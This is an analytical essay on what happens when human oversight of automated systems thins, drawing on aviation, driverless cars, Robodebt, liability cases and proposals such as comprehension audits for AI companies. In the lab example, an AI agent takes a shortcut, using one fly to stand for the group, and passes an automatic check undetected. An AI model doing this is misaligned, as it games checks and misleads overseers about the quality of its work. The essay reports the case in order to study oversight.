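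Aviation is the strongest evidence against the view that thinner oversight leads to more failures. In the 1950s a long-haul airliner might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Modern airliners need only two pilots, and automation does much of the flying. When manufacturers proposed dropping the flight engineer from their new jets, pilots' unions objected on safety grounds. A US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people were enough.

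The task force appears to have been right. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Airlines carried roughly ten times as many passengers in 2019 as in the mid-1970s, so safety improved faster than traffic grew, and the total number of deaths fell as well as the rate.

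We can't credit all of this to automation, and certainly not to smaller crews. Engines became more reliable over the same decades, and airliners gained devices that warn of high ground and other aircraft. Airbus, which has an interest in the answer, publishes statistics in which each new generation of jets has a lower rate of fatal accidents than the last, but newer jets differ from older ones in many ways besides their autopilots.

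Oversight of flying also did not shrink overall. While crews got smaller, airlines began analysing recorded data from routine flights, pilots began reporting their own mistakes to confidential schemes, and governments investigated accidents in great detail. The record therefore shows that crews can get smaller without more accidents when supervision grows elsewhere, but not what would have happened if all oversight had been reduced at once.

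Some manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, which concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe, with today's cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot on duty might fall ill or doze off with nobody there to notice, and would have nobody to catch their mistakes. The resting pilot would need time to become fully alert after waking. The study did not find that single-pilot cruising would cause more crashes, but the agency put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot.

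### Cars with no driver

Driverless taxis have less human oversight than airliners because no one on board supervises the driving. Remote staff give guidance when a car's software flags an unclear situation, but they do not watch each journey.

Waymo, the largest American operator, compares its crashes with an estimate of what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculated that they had been in 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 80% fewer causing any injury. An earlier study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re used insurance claims instead. Waymo's cars had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26.

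Waymo was involved in both comparisons, which is a reason to treat them with caution, but probably not to dismiss them. American operators have had to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator since 2021, so outsiders can check Waymo's crash figures. The figures for human drivers involve more judgement, because many minor crashes go unreported and Waymo has to estimate how many. That matters less for serious injuries, where the difference between Waymo and human drivers is largest.

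The figures did not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was less deadly than American drivers. This is the 3/n rule used earlier for insurance claims, applied to miles.

Injury statistics can also miss a fault that has not hurt anyone yet. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, which has no connection to Waymo, reported that its bus cameras had recorded the company's cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these incidents came after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. Every car in Waymo's fleet runs the same software, so they may all make the same mistake, unlike a single bad human driver. Waymo issued a recall that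 December to update the software.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

In three of these four cases, organisations removed human checks without a visible rise in serious failures. In the fourth, Centrelink, hundreds of thousands of people received false debts. Four conditions explain the difference better than the accuracy of the machine does. Centrelink's software had bugs, such as counting some earnings twice, but income averaging produced false debts even when the software worked as designed.

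| | Airlines | Waymo | Software company | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Crashes are public and costly | Injuries are hard to miss, near misses easier | Outages show quickly, hidden defects do not | False debts looked like savings |
| Reversibility | None after a crash | None after a crash, but the car can usually stop first | Developers can undo most changes | Refunds took years |
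| Stability of the task | Crews fly the same aircraft types for years | The company adds new areas gradually | Tools and models change within months | The agency went from the worst cases to nearly all |
| Independent investigation | State investigators with access to flight recorders | Compulsory crash reports and federal investigators | Researchers whom the company let in | An Ombudsman who relied on the department |

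Whether thinner oversight leads to more failures seems to depend most on feedback. An airline that flies unsafely loses aircraft and customers, so it has its own reasons to look for errors. Centrelink gained money from each false debt that someone paid, and a person who paid without complaint looked the same as a person who owed the money. Cigna was in a similar position when it expected only 5% of patients to appeal a refusal. When an organisation profits from its errors and its victims tend not to complain, a low number of complaints is almost no evidence that oversight is working.

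Aviation has a much better record than Robodebt, even though crashes are permanent and Robodebt's debts were not. Because nobody can undo a crash, regulators demand proof of safety before anyone boards. A firm that can undo its mistakes can reasonably check less in advance, but only if it finds them quickly. Choosing a safe default for when nobody responds also helps. A Waymo car that is unsure can usually stop and wait. Centrelink could similarly have raised no debt until someone had seen a payslip, but it treated a lack of response as confirmation.

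A good record with Centrelink's earlier data matching was a poor guide to later results, because the task had changed. The matching method stayed the same, as Glenn noted, but a mismatch used to be a reason for an officer to investigate and was now enough to send a bill. The cases also changed, from the 20,000 most suspicious files to hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

Independent investigation is valuable mainly when the other conditions fail, because an outsider can find errors that the organisation does not notice or prefers to ignore. But investigators must be able to get the facts for themselves. The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt within months of its rollout, early enough to have prevented most of the harm, but an official misled him. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and legally requiring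 officials to assist.

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially because they differ in many other ways. A comparison within one industry is more persuasive. The Boeing 737 MAX had the same crews and airlines as other airliners, and largely the same rules. But the regulator's understanding of MCAS was out of date, and the aircraft fell short of the usual safety record.

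The software company falls in between. It would learn of an outage within minutes and could undo the change that caused it, so its flat revert rate is reasonably good evidence that such failures have not become more common. For a security hole or a billing error that nobody notices, it has neither quick feedback nor an outside investigator, and the tools that write its code keep changing. If thinner review is causing damage there, the damage is most likely in code that appears to work.

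## Whether anyone still answers when responsibility is shared

When a hidden fault hurts someone, courts, investigators and the press look for a person or company to answer for it. They often find one, despite the usual worry that nobody will answer when responsibility is shared, but it may be whoever was closest to the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. Elish calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation instead, and it hides a responsibility gap by holding the wrong person responsible.

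Elish's clearest explanation of how this happens comes from aviation. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and that rule did not change for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification does not cover the handover, so when it goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be counted as having failed.

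Not every automated failure has this result. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. Elish points out that these accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to software. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. She therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, and around operators who could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix it.

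Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and she studied press coverage more than court rulings. Some experimental evidence supports her. In a 2020 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less.

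The legal equivalent is a "liability sink". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest party to sue but often not the most culpable. It suggests examining whether the operator faced unreasonable expectations or conflicting duties. That examination could also show that the operator had a fair chance to prevent the harm and didn't take it.

### Uber in Tempe

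On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

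| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The sensors detected Herzberg, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend, and an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view |
| 2.0 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second, to give Vasquez time to act |
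| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | She began to steer |

Uber's engineers had made several choices that left Vasquez as the last defence. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It would not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

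Managers had also weakened the human safeguards. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the videos. If they had watched regularly, they could have seen operators using their phones.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

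Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the last person in the chain of responsibility. The county attorney's office in charge of the case had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without explaining why, and sent the case back for a decision on other charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

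Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash, and phone records show that Vasquez was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said that it was playing on a second phone and that she was looking at a work messaging app, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". But the NTSB described long distraction as a typical effect of supervising a machine that seldom fails, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away, but it is much harder to justify charging only her when other people had designed a system in which one person looking away could be fatal.

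### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike a criminal charge against one person, a civil jury's verdict can divide responsibility. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

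Tesla's usual defence is to blame the driver. This worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In Florida, Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator and that no car could have prevented the crash. But the victims this time were bystanders, who had never agreed to supervise the system.

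In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Exlitem itemises what it awarded.

| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million (33%) |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million (all) |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla was therefore liable for about 74% of the money, although it was 33% at fault. The jury divided the first two sums because they compensate for a harm that two parties caused, but not the punitive damages, which punish a defendant's own conduct. McGee's share of the compensation was $86.4 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* notes. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the plaintiffs can't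 collect any unpaid part of McGee's share from Tesla.

Tesla disputes even its own share of the damages. It says a pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages it owes, which would reduce its total bill to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit was a multiple of all the compensatory damages, including McGee's share, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*. On that reading, the limit is three times $129 million, or $387 million, and the award is well within it.

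In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and in July several groups filed briefs supporting it. One argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish (Washington Legal Foundation, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

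If the verdict stands, it will be good evidence that a court can hold responsible a company that shaped the operator's behaviour, not just the operator. The case may not be typical, because courts had dismissed many similar cases or Tesla had settled them before trial. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused to settle this one for $60 million. An injured person who accepts a private settlement gets paid sooner, but the company doesn't have to explain itself in public.

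### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose, and the plane then stalled. Recovering from the stall required lowering the nose.

The design of the aircraft made their mistake harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. The plane hit the water less than four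 and a half minutes after the tubes froze.

Elish uses the crash as one of her main examples. The official French investigation listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its report that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes. Air France had also known, but delayed replacing its tubes while it waited for Airbus's recommendations, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster* (2026).

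French courts changed their minds about the companies more than once:

- In 2019 investigating judges closed the case without a trial. Prosecutors appealed, and the trial of both companies began in 2022.
- In April 2023 the trial court acquitted them. It found that they had made some errors of "imprudence", but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports.
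- On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. It found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

Airbus said that it would appeal again, as Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reported.

The acquittal shows how the problem of many hands can defeat a criminal case. The trial judges could not say for certain that both companies' carelessness had caused the deaths, because frozen sensors, confused pilots and weak training all contributed. According to Airways, the appeal court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate training. That reasoning is close to Thompson's view that people who should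 have known an error was likely cannot excuse themselves by blaming whoever made it.

"Solely" may be an overcorrection, since the pilots' actions clearly contributed. But the ruling shifts the blame from the pilots, who had minutes to act, to companies that had years. The ruling has limited practical force because the court could fine each company no more than €225,000, the legal maximum. Together, the two fines come to just under €2,000 for each person who died.

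### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

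Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at the same time, so each check could have taken longer than that. But the pace makes it reasonable to ask whether targets were being generated faster than people could verify them.

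Press reports blame several things. According to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), Bloomberg's investigation points to outdated data, satellite imagery and Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Newsweek, citing American officials, lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame for the strike, Outlook India reported in September. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

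The Pentagon has the facts, but by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, it had not released its findings. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of its intelligence. Members of Congress called for the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

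The retired general David Petraeus also said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if that is true, it does little to settle who was responsible. The person who approved the target may have had no practical way to find out that the intelligence was old, and the people who let it go out of date may never have seen the target list.

The case could end as an earlier one did. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military published a redacted investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) treats the punishments as a military example of a moral crumple zone, because nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack. Until the Pentagon publishes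 its findings on Minab, outsiders can't tell whether anyone will be held responsible for that strike, or whether they will be the right people.

### Who watches the AI in a hospital

These four cases began with a visible disaster, but a hospital's AI tool can get worse for months without causing one. Kroll and colleagues warn that if a medical chatbot recommends an unsafe medicine, the hospital will blame the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake. Someone else could have noticed earlier that the tool was making such mistakes, but only if it was that person's job to check for them.

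Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed clinicians, computer scientists, legal specialists and others who work on governing AI in healthcare. They found that hospitals widely accept the need to monitor AI after they start using it, but define the work poorly, do it inconsistently and undervalue it. Institutions reward people more for bringing in new tools than for maintaining old ones. They call the result a "responsibility vacuum", meaning continuing work that nobody has clearly taken on. Romanchuk and Bondar apply the term to a single approval instead.

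Interviews can show how this happens but not how common it is or how many patients it harms. A study of a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives some idea of what hospitals can miss without monitoring. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the tool, made by the software company Epic, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against their hospital's records in 2021. It had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. No hospital was required to do this check, though any with suitable records could have.

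The vendor, the IT department and the clinicians face a volunteer's dilemma, because each can reasonably assume that one of the others is monitoring the tool. A nurse who uses it every day sees too few cases to measure its error rate.

### How laws assign responsibility

Lawmakers can settle in advance who has to answer, and they have tried several ways of doing it.

The European Union's AI Act splits the duty of oversight between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. The overseer is a named individual, but the organisations pay any fines. On paper, this is a sensible guard against moral crumple zones,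 but EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The revised Product Liability Directive gives victims a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer must pay for death, injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and a manufacturer owes no less because an outsider also contributed to the harm. Under a rule like this, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation in the Florida case, assuming the court found a defect, and would have had to recover any share owed by McGee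 from him. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose insurer or welfare office wrongly refused to pay.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. This might have helped claimants overcome the kind of doubt about causation that led to the 2023 acquittal of Airbus and Air France, although that was a criminal case and the directive concerned civil claims.

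California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else, such as the system's operator, was at fault.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does protect the operator. Each self-driving car that the government authorises must have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be guilty of a driving offence while the car is driving itself, unless they fail to take over after a proper request. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act would probably not have helped Vasquez, who was supervising a prototype, or changed the position of McGee, who was using a driver-assistance system,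 because a human driver remains responsible in both cases. It does make it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead drivers to think the car drives itself.

British finance goes furthest in naming individuals. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, every senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager personally, but only if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

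The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the United States, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

| Law | Who answers | For what | Main defence or limit |
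|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (postponed) | Provider and user organisation | Making human oversight possible, and staffing it properly | Covers only high-risk systems, and pays victims nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive (from 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer, and sometimes importers or sellers | Injury, property damage or data loss from a defect | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time |
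| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault | Harm from an AI system's output | Proof that the fault did not cause the output |
| California AB 316 (in force) | Developer, modifier or user | Whatever existing law already covers | Any ordinary defence except that the AI acted autonomously |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (not fully in force) | Authorised company | How the car drives itself | The person on board answers again after ignoring a request to take over |
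| Senior managers regime (in force) | Named manager | Rule-breaking in his or her area | He or she took reasonable steps |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer | A model's unintended actions against third parties | Unsettled while the bill is a draft |

### Whether naming one person does better

In the three older cases, the companies that could have prevented the harm did answer for it, mostly by paying money, and in two of the cases only after years. The Florida verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the French convictions almost 17. Uber settled quickly but privately. No court held a manager at any of these companies personally responsible. The 737 MAX case is similar. American prosecutors charged only one person over the two crashes, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. In Robodebt, investigators named senior officials, but nobody has faced trial.

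The changes that made another accident less likely came much sooner, and not from the courts. Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death. Uber resumed testing that December with a second operator back in the car, Volvo's emergency braking left on, and cameras that alerted operators and supervisors when someone looked away from the road. Air France replaced the Pitot tubes throughout its fleet after the crash. Shared responsibility may work better for fixing a system than for deciding who should pay or go to prison. But these fixes came after people had died, and a company has more reason to act early if someone there expects to be held personally responsible.

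The senior managers regime tries to create that expectation. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly. Abarca was responsible for the supplier before anything went wrong and senior enough to have demanded better evidence that it was ready, rather than just being the operator nearest to the failure.

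It is less clear how much harm the regime prevents. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps run the regime, most firms reported that it had improved behaviour, but they may have answered favourably because they were reporting to their own regulator. Naming one executive can also let the others relax, or make that executive a crumple zone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. TSB's case avoided the worst of this because the bank was fined as well.

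Naming someone responsible is not enough. Before the crash, Uber's test programme had a person in charge of safety on paper. The NTSB found that its head of operations had been made safety manager as an extra duty, without experience in safety management, a safety department or a company safety plan. Vasquez also had a clearly defined duty. Neither arrangement gave a qualified person both the job of questioning the test programme and the means to change it. In Tempe, that person would have needed the power to refuse to send the cars out with only one operator.

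## Whether oversight itself can be expanded

Giving a qualified person the power to stop a system works only while that person can keep up with it. Once machines produce more decisions than people can check, Romanchuk and Bondar see three options, each with a drawback.

Oversight can grow in coverage, which is the share of decisions that a person or system checks. It can also grow in understanding, which is how well people can explain what the decisions do, what they are based on and how they might fail. Some measures increase coverage without adding any understanding.

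| Way out | Price | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the flow | The organisation gives up much of the speed it automated for | Understanding of each decision |
| Own results in batches | Somebody answers for errors they never saw | Understanding of the system and of a sample |
| Accept machine autonomy, with the organisation liable | Nobody owns any single decision, and the law for this barely exists | Mostly coverage |

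### Slowing the flow

A code reviewer who can understand 18 changes a day keeps control if her firm limits its agents to 18 changes a day. If the agents could produce 54, the firm gives up two-thirds of their potential output, and it probably bought them to avoid a limit like that.

A milder version slows agents only at chosen points. Passi and Singh argue for this kind of deliberate friction in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society. They think people can step in effectively only if they know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Builders often add pause buttons and approval prompts instead of a usable account of an agent's work, because the buttons and prompts are easier to make.

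| Practice | What the person does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, before the agent starts | Sets permissions and budgets, and explains the method | Somebody has to foresee the failure |
| Monitoring, while it works | Watches, approves steps, stops the agent | The agent acts faster than a person can read |
| Auditing, afterwards | Reconstructs what the agent did | Records are long and scattered, and the harm may be done |

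Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked, and checking every output would still have missed it.

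Reading the whole record is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite an example in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two presidential birthplaces were farthest apart. At 240 words a minute, an auditor would need half an hour to read them.

A well-chosen cue can save much of that time. The laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which alternate when it walks. If the two curves did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot would not reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

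The researchers disagreed about how much to steer the agent by giving it the method in advance. If they gave it too little, it made its own assumptions, but if they gave it too much, they had already done the scientifically interesting work themselves.

These cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not measure how much any practice improves oversight. But they make a good case that better tools can help an expert understand more work per hour. Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that this raises the limit without removing it, since a firm can always run more agents.

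### Owning results in batches

A firm can instead make one person answerable for a month's decisions, or for the whole system that makes them. She needs to know how the system works and how often it fails, but she does not need to read every case. This means she accepts some errors in advance. If a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1% wrong, she is answerable for 1,000 errors, most of which she will never see.

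Sampling tells her whether the system is failing more than she thinks. If a share f of decisions is faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is sound is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one faulty decision with probability P, she therefore needs:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

| Share that is faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
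|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The size of the batch hardly matters, as with the auditor's sample of refusals. The 3/n rule comes from the same formula, which gives an n of about 3/f for a 95% chance and a small f.

Even after 17 clean checks, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every fault, so she still has to understand the work she samples. If she notices only half of the faults, she needs 35 checks instead of 17 to be 99% sure of catching at least one failure when the failure rate is 25%.

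### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues designed "comprehension audits" for leading AI companies. The audits would use sampling to test whether people understand their own work.

An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The auditor then questions the people who directed the work and accepted the results, however much of the work AI did. The session resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. They get too little notice to cram, and may use software to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

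The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves, and the reasons for the main choices. It must also be familiar with the findings and the analysis behind them. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often can't. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer questions about it. The auditor judges what the team understood when it approved the work.

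| Result | Reason | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody could adequately explain every aspect examined | Work continues |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part | A manager gets a deadline to close it |
| Failure | There is a significant gap in an important part, or a pattern of gaps | The team stops development and any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the auditor confirms that it has fixed the problem |
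| Unable to assess | The meeting did not happen in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits per quarter would be enough to detect a serious loss of understanding, in which 25% of contributions would fail. Detecting a failure rate of 5% would take 90 audits, so they suggest choosing some cases by warning signs, such as a fall in the time people spend on review. Auditors would still have to pick others at random, because a sample of suspicious cases cannot show how common failure is.

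The audits directly test only whether people understand the sampled work. Any wider benefit depends on whether people try harder to understand their work because an auditor might question them. Bodkin and colleagues expect this, citing Mosier's experiment with pilots, but that is weak support because making the pilots more accountable had no significant effect. A halted release is a much stronger incentive than anything in a flight simulator, so the audits may work better, but nobody has tried them.

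Bodkin and colleagues also warn that an auditor who depends on a company for income or access may be lenient, so they favour compulsory audits by someone the company does not choose. To avoid moral crumple zones, they would hold the team collectively responsible and forbid managers to punish individuals for what an audit finds. They admit that their grading standards are immature and that few organisations have the expertise to do this work.

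Some researchers want to fully automate AI research, with no human inspection. If AI reviewers became reliable enough, it could seem wasteful to stop work because no person understands it. Bodkin and colleagues answer that human understanding should still be required until somebody makes a strong case that going without it is safe. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove people, as Europe's aviation regulator did on removing the second pilot.

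### Autonomy within fixed limits

Romanchuk and Bondar's third option is to let the machine decide and make the organisation liable for what it does. They acknowledge that this does not give each decision an owner, and that the necessary law and governance are largely undeveloped. An organisation that accepts this liability has good reason to limit how much damage the machine can do before anyone notices. Romanchuk and Bondar mention high-speed trading as a parallel. Financial regulators have had to develop such limits because computers can trade thousands of times before a person reads one order.

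On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. That September, staff of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their explanation. An investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size had taken the firm more than five hours.

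An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the contracts stabilised and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from what the securities had been worth moments earlier.

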